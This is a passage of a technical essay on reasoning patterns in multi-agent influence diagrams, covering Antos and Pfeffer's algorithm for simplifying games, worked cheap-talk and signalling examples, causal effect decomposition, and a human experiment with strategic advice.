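Testing the diagram once may not be enough, because when an agent stops responding to some fact, its action no longer carries information about that fact, and other agents may then be able to ignore the action. One therefore removes the information edges from ignorable observations and repeats the test until no more observations are ignorable. Under this version of the condition, a strategy is well-distinguishing if it uses only the remaining edges.

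The test has to cover whatever could matter for some numbers and strategies, because testing only for what matters in the equilibrium at hand would be too strict. Suppose Nina sees how a fair coin landed and calls heads or tails. Oscar, who knows neither the coin nor the call, bets on whether she called it correctly. A winning bet pays him 1 if he bet that she was right and 3 if he bet that she was wrong, and she gets 1 whenever he loses. In equilibrium she has to be right three times in four. At any other rate Oscar would always place the same bet, and she would want to change her calls. He has to bet each way half the time, so her expected utility is 0.5 whichever call she makes and however the coin landed. But she cannot be right three times in four without using the coin. If she ignored it, she would be right only half the time and Oscar would always bet that she was wrong. She would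 then do better by calling the coin correctly, so the game has no equilibrium in which she ignores it. Under the diagram test, she may use the coin, because her payoff depends on it as well as on her call.

Antos and Pfeffer report Pfeffer and Gal's result that the well-distinguishing strategies always include a Nash equilibrium. Milch and Koller's argument for safely removing edges shows why one should expect this. If the agents are playing an equilibrium of the diagram without the ignorable edges, and one agent then gets an observation it has been ignoring, that agent cannot gain from the observation because it already has a best rule that doesn't use it. The equilibrium of the smaller game is therefore also an equilibrium of the original game.

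Milch and Koller's argument requires agents to remember enough that no agent's own decisions rely on one another in a circle. In their example, a film star picks one of two restaurants tonight and again next week. She wants to avoid a robot admirer tonight and would also like to choose the same restaurant both times, but next week she won't remember where she went. She knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team. Using this fact on only one night gains her nothing. If she uses it on both nights, she can work out next week where she went, and the robot still can't predict her. So an equilibrium of the reduced game, in which she ignores the team and picks at random, is not an equilibrium of the original game.

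### Why the cases run out at four

The proof depends on how paths can run through a diagram. If agent A's decision D is motivated, at least one path of arrows leads from D to A's utility. If any such path contains no decision other than D, the pattern is a direct effect.

Otherwise A's action matters only because somebody responds to it. Let E be the first decision at which this happens, and let B be the agent who makes it. B's rule at E depends on some observation that D affects. Because B plays a well-distinguishing strategy, that observation is not ignorable, so an open path connects it to B's utility. Together with the arrows from D to the observation, this gives a path between D and B's utility. It can run in three ways:

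- It leaves D along an arrow and follows the arrows all the way to B's utility. A's action changes what B stands to gain, which is manipulation.
- It leaves D along an arrow but later turns, at a collider that B's observations open, and runs against the arrows. This is revealing-denying.
- It leaves D against an arrow. A's action then reflects some fact that bears on B's payoff, which is signalling.

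A path from D has only three possible forms: it leaves against an arrow, it leaves along an arrow and keeps following the arrows, or it leaves along an arrow and later goes against one.

Signalling also requires that the fact matter to A, and it does because A's strategy is well-distinguishing. A full proof must also cover influence that passes through several agents in turn, each of whom needs a reason to respond.

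To prove the converse, one has to find numbers that make the decision matter for each diagram with the right paths. The examples of the tool, the certificate and the prosecutor's investigation provide such numbers for three of the patterns in small diagrams. If a path is longer, each extra variable can copy the one before it.

### An adviser who wants the same thing whatever the facts

The restriction rules out some equilibria that people would miss, even though it looks harmless in the hat example, where nobody would miss Oscar's rule. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) describes equilibria of this kind for advisers whose wishes do not depend on the facts, such as salespeople who want the higher commission whichever product suits the customer.

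In their opening example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Only the think tank knows which is good, but the lawmaker knows what the think tank wants. He passes a reform only if he is confident enough that it is good, and these payoffs put his threshold at 0.75, as in the original.

| Lawmaker's choice | Lawmaker's payoff | Think tank's payoff |
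|---|---|---|
| Pass reform 1 | 1 if it is good, 0 if not | 1 |
| Pass reform 2 | 1 if it is good, 0 if not | 2 |
| Keep the status quo | 0.75 | 0 |

If the lawmaker learns nothing, he expects 0.5 from either reform, so he keeps the status quo and the think tank gets 0. Honesty is not an equilibrium, because if he believed every recommendation, the think tank would recommend reform 2 even when reform 1 was the good one.

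The think tank can make itself believable by making its favourite message less informative. Suppose it always recommends reform 2 when reform 2 is good. When reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 1 two times in three and reform 2 the rest of the time. A recommendation of reform 1 then proves that reform 1 is good, and the lawmaker passes it. After a recommendation of reform 2, the probability that reform 2 is good is

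0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75.

The lawmaker now expects 0.75 from either reform 2 or the status quo, so he is willing to toss a coin between them. If he does, the think tank expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 from recommending reform 2, the same as it gets from recommending reform 1. It is therefore willing to mix its messages in these proportions, and neither side can gain by changing strategy.

The think tank gets 1 instead of 0. The lawmaker hears the conclusive message one time in three, so he expects

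1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.833,

compared with 0.75 without advice.

No equilibrium gives the think tank more than 1. All the messages it sends must give it the same payoff, or it would send only the best one. The lawmaker's belief in reform 2 must average 0.5 across messages, so at least one message leaves that belief at 0.5 or lower, and that message can give the think tank at most 1.

The restriction to well-distinguishing strategies excludes this equilibrium. The think tank's payoff depends only on what the lawmaker does, so which reform is good is ignorable for it. Under the restriction, it would have to send each message just as often whichever reform is good. The lawmaker would then learn nothing and keep the status quo, leaving both sides worse off.

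The equilibrium does not yet contradict an unrestricted version of the theorem, because the think tank is indifferent between its two messages and so its decision isn't motivated. If the think tank can also stay silent, and the lawmaker responds to silence by keeping the status quo, then silence is worth 0 to the think tank and either message is worth 1. Its decision is now motivated, but none of the four patterns is present, because signalling requires the hidden fact to matter to the sender and it doesn't matter to the think tank.

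The trouble also arises with ordinary, truthful advice. Lipnowski and Ravid consider a seller who wants to make a sale but doesn't mind which product the buyer chooses. Suppose the values of two products to the buyer are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She also has an alternative whose value, known only to her, has the same distribution. Without advice, she expects 0.5 from either product and buys half the time. If the seller truthfully names the better product, she expects 2/3 from it and buys two-thirds of the time. Both sides gain on average, and the seller has no reason to lie, since naming the worse product would produce a sale just as often. Yet a seller with a well-distinguishing strategy could not give this advice, because the products' values don't affect the seller's payoff from any given sale.

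### Whether the restriction is reasonable

One defence is simplicity. An agent that sees ten yes-or-no facts has to plan for 1,024 possible observations. If four of the facts are ignorable, it can drop them and plan for 64. No agent gains by using the ignorable facts, as long as the others keep their strategies.

That proviso is the weak point of the defence. Milch and Koller discuss a different film star, who wants the better meal and can see where the robot goes. The robot knows which restaurant has better food but cares only about eating where she eats. In one equilibrium, the robot goes to the better restaurant and she follows it, so both get what they want. The robot could ignore the food and lose nothing as long as she kept following. But she would then have no reason to follow, so removing the information the robot could ignore eliminates this equilibrium. Milch and Koller suggest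 that "Would anyone care if agent a ignored X at D?" might be a better test, but they leave it to future work. Antos and Pfeffer concede a similar loss in a card-guessing game they use to demonstrate their algorithm.

A better defence is that the lost equilibria are fragile. The think tank has to mislead the lawmaker exactly one time in three when reform 1 is good, though it gains nothing by getting the proportion right. Now suppose that it values reform 2 at 2 + t, where t is a small private taste that varies continuously and is independent of which reform is good. If the lawmaker passes reform 2 with probability r after hearing it recommended, the think tank compares r(2 + t) with 1. Except at one value of t, it strictly prefers to send one of the messages, and its preference is the same whichever reform is good. Its recommendation then depends only on its taste, so the lawmaker learns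 nothing about the reforms and keeps the status quo. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for a general class of games. When the sender has private idiosyncrasies and its preferences are statistically independent of the receiver's, persuasion is generically impossible, meaning that it fails in all but exceptional cases.

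Private tastes don't do this to every equilibrium in which agents randomise. A penalty taker may slightly prefer the left on some days and the right on others, and the goalkeeper still faces an unpredictable mixture. But the think tank's mixture has to vary with a fact the think tank doesn't care about, and a taste unrelated to that fact can't produce that variation.

If the think tank slightly prefers good policy, on the other hand, its advice can still influence the lawmaker. Suppose it gets an extra 0.1 whenever he passes the good reform, and that he passes reform 2 with probability 0.55 after hearing it recommended. When reform 1 is good, either message is worth 1.1 to the think tank. When reform 2 is good, recommending it is worth 0.55 × 2.1 ≈ 1.16, and recommending reform 1 is worth 1. The think tank can therefore send the same messages as before, and the lawmaker still expects 0.833.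 But the hidden fact now matters to the think tank, so its strategy is well-distinguishing and the pattern is signalling. If it slightly preferred the bad reform to pass, it could not persuade him at all.

This is probably the best reply to the objection. Most shop assistants would rather not sell somebody the wrong product, if only because lying is unpleasant or the customer may come back. A diagram that leaves out this preference contains no reason for the assistant to give honest advice, and the theorem correctly implies that it contains none. But the reply requires the modeller to notice such small preferences and put them in the utility nodes.

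The think tank could also commit to a reporting rule before learning which reform was good, and let the lawmaker inspect the rule. It would then be in the prosecutor's position, and the pattern would be revealing-denying. If it used the same rule and the lawmaker passed reform 2 whenever he was indifferent, its expected payoff would be 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 ≈ 1.67. The restriction allows this because the lawmaker is responding to a report that is relevant to his own payoff.

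### Conventions and punishments

Antos and Pfeffer consider the restriction reasonable for computational agents but say it is unclear whether people ignore signals that have no effect on their utility. People respond to many things that look irrelevant, such as hats and handshakes. Many of these responses are conventions, which the theorem handles better than the hat example suggests.

Suppose Nina owns one of two restaurants, and Oscar and his friend Petra want to eat together but cannot talk beforehand. Both can see Nina's hat, and they habitually go to her restaurant if it is red and to the other one if it is blue. The colour does not by itself affect the food or the company. But because Petra follows the habit, Oscar will have company at Nina's restaurant if the hat is red and will eat alone there if it is blue. The hat changes what he stands to gain through its effect on Petra's choice,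 so Nina's reason for wearing red is manipulation in the technical sense.

Whether the habit is well-distinguishing depends on how one removes the ignorable edges. Testing one decision at a time keeps the hat as an observation, since each friend might need it to predict the other. Milch and Koller also give a procedure that starts with no observations and adds back only those that an agent could use. It leaves out the hat, because neither friend gains by watching it if the other doesn't. Under this stricter procedure, the friends could not follow the habit, but they could still meet by always going to the same restaurant.

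Punishments work if somebody has a reason to punish. If Oscar dislikes rewarding people in blue hats, or has promised a prize for red and would feel bad about breaking his word, the colour affects his payoff and Nina's reason is again manipulation. If he withholds the prize only because Petra would otherwise punish him, Petra needs a reason to punish too. In a finite diagram, this chain ends with somebody who has no later punishment to fear. If punishing lowers that person's payoff, the threat is not credible. If it leaves the payoff unchanged, that person is as indifferent as Oscar was at the start, and the theorem does not cover the case.

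The chain can also end with two people who need to coordinate. Oscar and Petra can punish Nina for wearing a blue hat by eating at the other restaurant, and each has a good reason to go there because the other person will.

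## Finding the reasons in a diagram by algorithm

Each of the four patterns is a set of paths, and a computer can search a diagram for paths quickly. In 2008 Antos and Pfeffer published an algorithm that finds the patterns this way. It can list the reasons an agent might have for preferring an action. It can also make a game easier to solve, because anyone looking for an equilibrium can let an agent choose at random at a decision with none of the patterns, then work on the rest of the game.

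Smaller games are useful because nobody knows a fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium. Antos and Pfeffer cite a 2006 proof by Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues that the problem is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would also quickly solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast method.

The algorithm takes a MAID and works as follows:

1. Assume that every decision is effective.
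2. Test each decision for direct effect, manipulation, signalling and revealing-denying, stopping at the first pattern found.
3. If a decision has none of them, delete its information edges and turn it into a chance node at which every action is equally likely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining decision has a pattern.
5. Delete the information edges that d-separation shows to be useless.
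6. If anything has changed since the last time step 2 began a new round, start another round. Otherwise stop.

The algorithm must repeat its steps because one deletion can make others possible. For example, once an agent acts at random, someone who hoped to influence others through that agent may lose that reason to care which action they choose.

### Observations an agent can ignore

Step 5 uses Milch and Koller's test for ignorable observations. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) traces similar tests for a single decision-maker back to the late 1990s.

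Starting with no information edges and adding the useful ones can leave far fewer edges than starting with the full diagram and deleting the useless ones. Milch and Koller show this with a larger version of their road example, in which plots lie on both sides of the road and each owner sees every building further north. An owner in the tenth row sees 18 buildings and the type of their own land. Each of these has three possibilities, so there are 3¹⁹ combinations, or about 1.2 billion. Each owner wants to predict what the neighbour across the road will build, and that neighbour might be taking the oldest buildings into account. Neither can safely ignore those buildings unless the other does, so the deletion method can't remove those edges. If the diagram starts with no edges, neither owner is watching the old buildings, so neither gains by starting to. Each owner ends up observing only their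 own land and the two buildings immediately to the north, which makes 27 combinations.

The two procedures give the same result if no decisions rely on one another in a circle. In the road example, the decisions of neighbours across the road do rely on one another in this way.

Antos and Pfeffer describe their step as removing edges, but the procedure they print starts with no edges and adds back the useful ones. The procedure needs two corrections. Its d-separation test omits the agent's own action, which their proof includes. It also records a change every time it finds a useful edge, even one it has already restored, so it would never stop if any edge were useful.

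A test is complete if, for every observation it keeps, some choice of numbers in the diagram makes that observation worth having. Completeness is harder to prove when there are several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first graphical test proved complete for diagrams with more than one decision. The proof covers soluble diagrams, where the best decision rules can be found one at a time.

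### Why the order does not matter

The algorithm ends with the same diagram whichever decision or edge it examines first. Deletions can destroy patterns but never create them, because any path in the smaller diagram was already in the larger one. A decision without a pattern will therefore still lack one after other deletions, and a useless observation will stay useless, so the algorithm eventually removes both in any order. It must also stop, because no round adds anything to the diagram.

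Antos and Pfeffer's key lemma is too general because it covers the deletion of any edge. Suppose the employer in the certificate example could see an applicant's talent. Seeing it would block the back-door path, so applicants would have no reason to signal. Deleting the edge from talent to her decision would give them a reason. However, the algorithm would not delete that edge, because knowing an applicant's talent gives her information about her payoff.

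The running time is

O(D²N²E),

where D is the number of decisions, N is the number of nodes of all kinds and E is the number of edges. The O means that the time grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. The bound comes from three facts:

- Checking whether a set of observations blocks a path at a given node takes time proportional to E at most.
- The tests use at most about D × N different sets of observations, and may have to check each set at N nodes. By storing the answers, the algorithm avoids repeating a check, so one round takes time proportional to DN²E at most.
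- The number of rounds is at most proportional to D, because the algorithm soon stops once it runs out of decisions to eliminate.

Doubling D, N and E together multiplies the bound by 32. A game tree grows much faster. With three options per choice, ten choices give 59,049 end points and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

### A card game with three players

Antos and Pfeffer demonstrate the algorithm on a game in which player B has to guess whether a card is high, medium or low. Player A sees the card and tells B what it is, truthfully or not. Player C also sees the card and tries to predict B's guess.

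| Player | Observes before choosing | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | the card | $10, $5 or $2 if B guesses high, medium or low, whatever the card is |
| B | A's claim and C's prediction | $10 for guessing the card correctly |
| C | the card | $10 for predicting B's guess correctly |

The three decisions rely on one another, so the standard method has to solve them together. The tree has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 end points, one for each combination of choices. (Counting the deal of the card as well would make it 81.)

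In Antos and Pfeffer's account, the algorithm simplifies the game in four steps:

1. None of the patterns holds for A, who wants B to guess high whatever the card is. A's claim becomes random, and the edge from the card to A disappears.
2. The card now tells C nothing about C's own payoff, so the edge from the card to C disappears.
3. A's claim is random, so the edge from A to B disappears.
4. C's prediction no longer reflects the card, so the edge from C to B disappears.

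Another round changes nothing, because B and C both have direct effects on their own payoffs. This leaves two small trees with nine end points each. One combines B's guess with the card, and the other combines C's prediction with B's guess.

The reduction in size grows quickly if more players like C join the game, each of whom sees the card, tries to predict B's guess and shows B the prediction. With n such players, the original tree has 3ⁿ⁺² end points, while the simplified game has n + 1 trees with nine end points each. With ten such players, the original tree has 531,441 end points and the simplified game has 99 in total.

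The first step in this account is doubtful. The card can affect A's payoff without going through A's decision, because C may respond to the card and B may respond to C. A's decision therefore meets all five conditions for signalling. The printed test misses this only because it starts the back-door path in the wrong place.

The simplification still works if step 5 of the algorithm starts with no information edges. Neither A nor C then gains anything by looking at the card if the other ignores it, and B has no reason to observe either of them. All four edges disappear at once, and in the next round A's decision has no pattern because nobody observes it. But if step 5 deleted useless edges one at a time, A and C would each have a reason to use the card because the other did, and the game would not get any simpler.

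### Equilibria kept and lost

Antos and Pfeffer prove that adding a random choice at each decision the algorithm removed turns any equilibrium of the simplified game into an equilibrium of the original. The agents who make those choices cannot gain by choosing differently, since they had no reason to prefer any action. Milch and Koller's argument for removing edges shows that the other agents cannot gain by using the observations they have lost.

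The reverse does not hold. Suppose the three cards are equally likely, C always names the true card and B copies C. B always guesses correctly and C always matches B, so each gets $10 and neither can do better. A cannot change anything because B ignores A. This is an equilibrium of the original game, but it has no equivalent in the simplified game, where B has to guess blindly and expects only $3.33, while C can get no more than before.

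The algorithm loses this equilibrium because C, like the think tank advising the lawmaker, has no stake in the hidden fact. Honesty costs C nothing and is worth $6.67 to B, but the diagram gives C no reason to be honest.

In a shorter paper, Antos and Pfeffer give their own example of a lost equilibrium, but the loss is smaller than they suggest. In that version, C wins by guessing differently from B. A always claims that the card is high, B always believes A, and C picks medium or low. Since B learns nothing from A's claim, B would do equally well by always guessing high without listening. The simplified game allows that rule, which leads to the same guesses and payoffs.

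The equilibria lost in simplifying the game may include the best ones, so the simplified game doesn't reliably show how well the players could do. This may not matter to somebody who needs only one equilibrium.

### Testing a worker with a moderate offer

The algorithm can list the reasons in a game, instead of simplifying the game, if it is changed to record each pattern and keep searching. Antos and Pfeffer do this for a game in which a principal hires the same worker for two tasks. The principal cannot see whether the worker is good or bad, and good workers are more willing to make an effort. Before each task, the principal offers a price and the worker then decides how hard to work. The quality of the first result changes the worker's reputation, which the principal considers before making the second offer.

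| Decision | Pattern | Reason for caring about it |
|---|---|---|
| Both offers and both efforts | direct effect | each choice affects the chooser's own payoff |
| Both offers | manipulation | a higher price makes effort more attractive to the worker |
| First effort | manipulation | good work may bring a better second offer |
| First effort | signalling | the principal can infer the worker's type from it |
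| First offer | signalling | the worker can infer his current reputation from it |
| First offer | revealing-denying | it affects how much the principal can learn about the worker's type |

The last entry is the least obvious. If the first offer is very generous, both types of worker may work hard for it, and the principal learns little about which type she has hired. A moderate offer may lead only a good worker to work hard. By making it, she risks a bad result on the first task to find out whether she can trust the worker with the second.

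An invented example shows when the risk is worth taking. Good and bad workers are equally likely. The first task is worth 20 to the principal if the worker does it well, and she can offer either 11 or 4, paid only for good work. A good worker always tries hard because he takes pride in his work, while a bad one has to be paid for the effort, which costs him 10. For the second task, she must pay 4 in advance. Good work on it is worth 10 to her, but a bad worker will take the money and do nothing useful.

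| First offer | Expected gain from the first task | Expected gain from the second task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20 − 11 = 9 | ½ × 10 − 4 = 1 | 10 |
| 4 | ½ × (20 − 4) = 8 | ½ × (10 − 4) = 3 | 11 |

At 11, both types do the first task well, so she learns nothing from the result. She hires the worker again because she still expects to gain 1. At 4, only a good worker does well, so she hires again only after a good result. By making the moderate offer, she loses 1 on the first task and gains 2 on the second.

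The diagram contains the path First offer → First effort ← Type → Second effort → Principal's payoff. The first effort is a collider, and the principal opens the path by seeing the result. She is gathering information for later use, as Leila was when she tried the new restaurant, but here the result also depends on a worker with his own aims. A bad worker could fake a good result at the moderate price. He would get 4 for each task and lose 10 from the effort, leaving him 2 worse off than if he did nothing. If the second task paid more than 6, faking would be worthwhile, and a good result would no longer prove that the worker was good.

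Antos and Pfeffer wrote the explanations of these patterns themselves, because the algorithm produces only paths. Listing every pattern can take much longer than checking whether a decision has one, since the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the diagram. Antos and Pfeffer later described the search time as polynomial in both the size of the diagram and the number of patterns. They ran the algorithm on the first four rounds of a repeated game with no fixed end, whose full diagram would be infinite.

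### What the search leaves out

The algorithm uses only the graph. When poison costs Alice 2.1, she is indifferent about using it, but her decision still has a direct effect and the algorithm keeps it. Antos and Pfeffer acknowledge that examining the numbers could simplify some games further. They also point out that the algorithm doesn't measure how much any pattern is worth to the agent, so it lists minor reasons alongside major ones.

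They also do not know how much time the algorithm saves in a typical game. The card game was a favourable example, and they did not try to calculate an average because it is hard to say which games are typical. They argue for using the algorithm anyway because it takes very little computation compared with finding an equilibrium. It is most useful for large diagrams, where a person would struggle to see which observations matter.

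PyCID, a freely available Python library that Fox and colleagues presented in 2021, can find the four patterns in a diagram with several agents. It can also test which observations are requisite, show which decisions rely on which, and find equilibria in which nobody randomises. It can generate random diagrams too, which helps in searching for counterexamples to conjectures. Fox and colleagues do not present PyCID as an implementation of the full 2008 simplification algorithm.

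Fox and colleagues' documentation for PyCID 0.8.2 also lists mixed equilibria, in which agents may randomise. This version still finds reasoning patterns in diagrams with several agents, but it analyses incentives, such as value of information and instrumental control, only in diagrams with a single decision. Somebody studying the principal and the worker could therefore use PyCID to find the patterns and the equilibria, but would have to work out separately how much each reason contributes to a choice.

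## Measuring how much each reason counts

A path in a diagram shows that a reason is possible, but not how much it counts. In 2009 Antos and Pfeffer proposed scoring each action separately on every pattern present at a decision, so that the person choosing could see the reasons for and against each action.

| Pattern | Score of an action |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | the payoff the agent expects at the utility nodes it can reach without passing through anyone else's decision |
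| Manipulation | what the agent gains because another agent sees the action and responds to it |
| Signalling | what the agent gains because another agent changes its beliefs about the hidden fact |
| Revealing-denying | what the agent gains because the action changes how much another agent, or the same agent later, can learn |

The score for manipulation compares the action with some reference action, such as doing nothing. In the example of the certificate that teaches nothing, a talented worker who gets one loses 1 through the direct effect and gains 3 through signalling. These add up to 2, the certificate's total value to him.

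### When the parts do not add up

Antos and Pfeffer warn that an action's total value is not simply the sum of its scores if the patterns use overlapping parts of the diagram. Suppose an employer can offer a worker a bonus of 4 that he gets only if he makes an effort. The effort costs him 3 and earns the employer 10. He would gain 1 by making the effort with the bonus on offer and lose 3 by making it without, so he makes the effort only if she offers the bonus.

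| Employer's payoff | Worker makes no effort | Worker makes the effort |
|---|---|---|
| **No offer** | 0 | 10 |
| **Offer** | 0 | 6 |

The offer raises her payoff from 0 to 6. The direct part of this gain is the change in her payoff when only the offer changes and the worker's effort stays fixed. If he makes no effort, as he would without the offer, she never pays the bonus and the direct part is 0. If he makes the effort, as he would with the offer, she pays the bonus and the direct part is −4. The rest of the gain, which comes from the change in his choice, is therefore either 6 or 10. This ambiguity did not arise with the tool she could buy for him, because it cost her 4 whether or not he worked.

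Statisticians have the same difficulty in causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which can cause clots too, so its total effect could hide the direct one.

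Pearl's natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had anyway. For the natural indirect effect, the cause stays as it was and the intermediate variable takes the value it would have had under the change. Write Y(x, m) for the employer's payoff, where x is 1 if she makes the offer and m is the worker's effort, and M(x) for the effort he makes in response to x. Then

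natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0 − 0 = 0,

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 10 − 0 = 10.

These add up to 10 instead of 6, because she pays the bonus only if she has offered it and he has worked. Pearl proves that the total effect is always the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. If she withdrew the offer and he kept working, she would save 4, so the total effect is 10 − 4 = 6. In linear models, reversing a change reverses the sign of its direct effect, so the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

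*Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) gives formulas for both ways of splitting a total effect. The useful split depends on the question. Pearl mentions a firm that considers hiding a decision from a competitor or pretending to have made one. Similarly, the employer would gain 0 if she made an offer the worker never heard about, and 10 if he believed she had made an offer when she hadn't. If she only wants to know whether to make the offer, she needs the total effect, which is 6.

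Averaging can also make the parts add up. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a hospital in which an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override it. For treatments that had failed, they estimated how much a different action would have changed the outcome through each agent's later decisions. Added together, the separate effects through the clinician and the AI system differed from their combined effect by up to 95%. They therefore used the Shapley value, which adds the contributors in every possible order and averages what each one adds. For the bonus, this gives −2 for the direct effect and 8 for the worker's response. The sum is right, but making the offer would not cost the employer 2 in any situation.

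Separating manipulation from signalling is harder still, because both affect the agent's payoff through the same decision by someone else. Suppose a course is evidence of talent and also teaches a skill that would make anyone worth hiring. A talented worker who takes it gets a job worth 3 to him. The employer would still hire him if the course only showed talent or only taught the skill. Removing either reason therefore leaves his payoff unchanged, which suggests that each is worth 0, even though either would be worth 3 on its own.

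### A game on a coloured board

Antos and Pfeffer tested their scores by offering them as advice to people playing a repeated game. A principal and an agent play on a board of 25 squares, each in one of four colours. The agent starts in one corner, eight steps from a goal in the opposite corner. Each player gets five random chips and cannot see the other's. To step onto a square, the agent must give up a chip of the same colour. In each round, the principal can give her some of his chips, and then she moves as far as she likes.

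The agent is equally likely to be a goal-lover or a chip-lover, and her type stays the same throughout the game. The principal doesn't know which type she is.

| Player | Points in each round |
|---|---|
| Principal | 50 for each chip he keeps and 65 for each step closer to the goal that the agent finishes |
| Goal-lover | 20 for each step closer to the goal, plus 250 for reaching it |
| Chip-lover | 20 for each chip she has left |

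The game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, so players can't plan backwards from a known last round. If it continues, the same two players get a new board and new chips. The pattern-finding algorithm found five reasoning patterns, and the advice included a number for each.

| Pattern | Reason | Number in the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, principal | giving chips away costs him points | the cost of the transfer |
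| Manipulation, principal | extra chips may bring the agent closer to the goal | points he expects from her extra movement, compared with giving nothing |
| Revealing-denying, principal | her response helps him work out her type | extra points he expects next round from knowing more about it |
| Direct effect, agent | moving changes her own score | her score this round |
| Signalling, agent | her move is evidence of her type | extra points she expects next round, compared with staying put |

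Players could ask about a particular transfer or move, and a plain text window showed the numbers with an explanation. The advice to principals also included the probability that the agent was a goal-lover. Agents were told that a chip-lover should try to spend at least as many chips as the principal had given her, because otherwise he would recognise her type and stop giving her chips.

The program did not recommend a best action. Antos and Pfeffer wanted players to weigh the reasons themselves, and they cite an earlier experiment by Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma in which people were reluctant to follow recommended strategies.

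The numbers are calculated only one round ahead, so they can understate the value of information. As with Leila's new restaurant, what the principal learns is worth more the longer he can use it, and an average of nine more rounds will follow. A transfer that reveals the agent's type may therefore be worth making even if it costs more than the principal would gain in the next round alone.

### Predicting the other player

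Calculating the scores requires predicting what the players will do at decisions outside the pattern. The principal also needs to know how each type of agent tends to move in order to infer anything from a move. An equilibrium would supply these predictions, but this game is hard to solve and probably has many equilibria, and people don't always play one. Antos and Pfeffer note that programs playing the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors tournaments finished in the middle of the rankings.

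They assumed instead that each player thinks only about the current round and usually, but not always, chooses well. Under their model, called quantal response, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λπ(a)) / Σ exp(λπ(b)),

where π(a) is the payoff the player expects from a, and the sum runs over every available action b. If λ is 0, the player chooses completely at random. As λ grows, the player becomes more likely to choose the best action. Antos and Pfeffer set λ to 0.5 because that value explained people's behaviour well in a trial run.

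*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) used this kind of choice rule to define an equilibrium in which every player responds imperfectly to the others' imperfect play. Computing that equilibrium requires finding every player's strategy at once. The short-sighted version is easier to compute because the agent moves last in each round, so her probabilities depend only on her own payoffs.

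What the principal infers depends on whether it allows for imperfect choices. A chip-lover who thought only about the current round and never made mistakes would never move. A principal who expected chip-lovers to behave this way would take a single step as proof that the agent was a goal-lover.

How much imperfection λ = 0.5 allows depends on the units of the payoffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that multiplying every payoff by some number divides the fitted λ by the same number. If Antos and Pfeffer measured payoffs in points, a chip-lover choosing between staying put and taking one step would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to stay, so one step would still be almost conclusive evidence that a player is a goal-lover. If they counted a chip as 1 instead of 20, a chip-lover would be only 1.65 times as likely to stay, and one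 step would raise the probability of a goal-lover from 0.5 to about 0.62. They remark that the model has chip-lovers moving a little "a good deal of the time", which suggests that they rescaled the payoffs, although they don't mention doing so.

The assumption that players ignore later rounds also conflicts with the advice to agents, which partly concerns those rounds. A chip-lover who follows the advice will move more than the model predicts, so the program will overestimate the probability that she is a goal-lover. Antos and Pfeffer accept that the advice is only as good as its assumptions, but say they got good results without great effort to be realistic.

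### What the advice achieved

Eighteen people took part in two sessions, and half the people in each session had access to the advice. Subjects changed opponents, and sometimes roles, between games. Antos and Pfeffer divided each subject's average score in a role by the average for everyone in that role, then averaged the results over the subject's roles. The group with access scored 1.19, which was 37% higher than the 0.87 scored by the group without it. Antos and Pfeffer report that this difference is significant at the 1% level but do not name the test.

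Subjects without access to the advice scored 11% higher against one another than against people who had it. Antos and Pfeffer conclude that a player is always better off using the advice, whether or not the opponent has it too, but the average scores in points do not fit that conclusion well.

| Who had access to advice | Principal's score | Goal-lover's score | Chip-lover's score |
|---|---|---|---|
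| **The player and the opponent** | 297.5 | 20.5 | 130 |
| **Only the player** | 605 | 60.5 | 150 |
| **Only the opponent** | 297.5 | 140 | 100 |
| **Neither** | 295 | 60 | 130 |

Chip-lovers did better with advice, whether or not the principal had it too. Principals did much better with advice when the agent had none, but no better when the agent also had it. This could be because advised chip-lovers were misleading the program about their type, or it could be chance. Against principals who had advice, goal-lovers averaged 20.5 when they also had it and 140 when they didn't.

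The figure of 605 is also hard to reconcile with the scoring rules. A chip-lover who finishes with 100 points has spent only as many chips as the principal gave her, so the principal finishes with at most 325. If goal-lovers average 140, their principals can average at most 605. Principals who met both types should therefore have averaged less than 605, unless the entries in the table are averages over different rounds.

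Antos and Pfeffer acknowledge that the advice did not generally raise the players' total score. With the two types of agent weighted equally, the principal and the agent together averaged about 373 points when both had advice and 390 when neither did. So some of the 37% gain may be points that advised players took from the others, and the figure does not measure how much a group would gain if everybody had advice.

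Nine people in each group is a small sample, especially because a goal-lover's score jumps by 250 when she reaches the goal. The subjects also played against one another, so their results were not independent. A test that treated them as independent could make the difference look more certain than it was.

The paper describes the 37% difference in two ways. In the introduction, it is between subjects who actively used the advice and those who had no access or chose not to use it. In the results, it is between subjects with access and those without. The second comparison is better evidence, because people who choose to ask for advice may be more careful players anyway. Antos and Pfeffer don't report how often subjects asked for advice.

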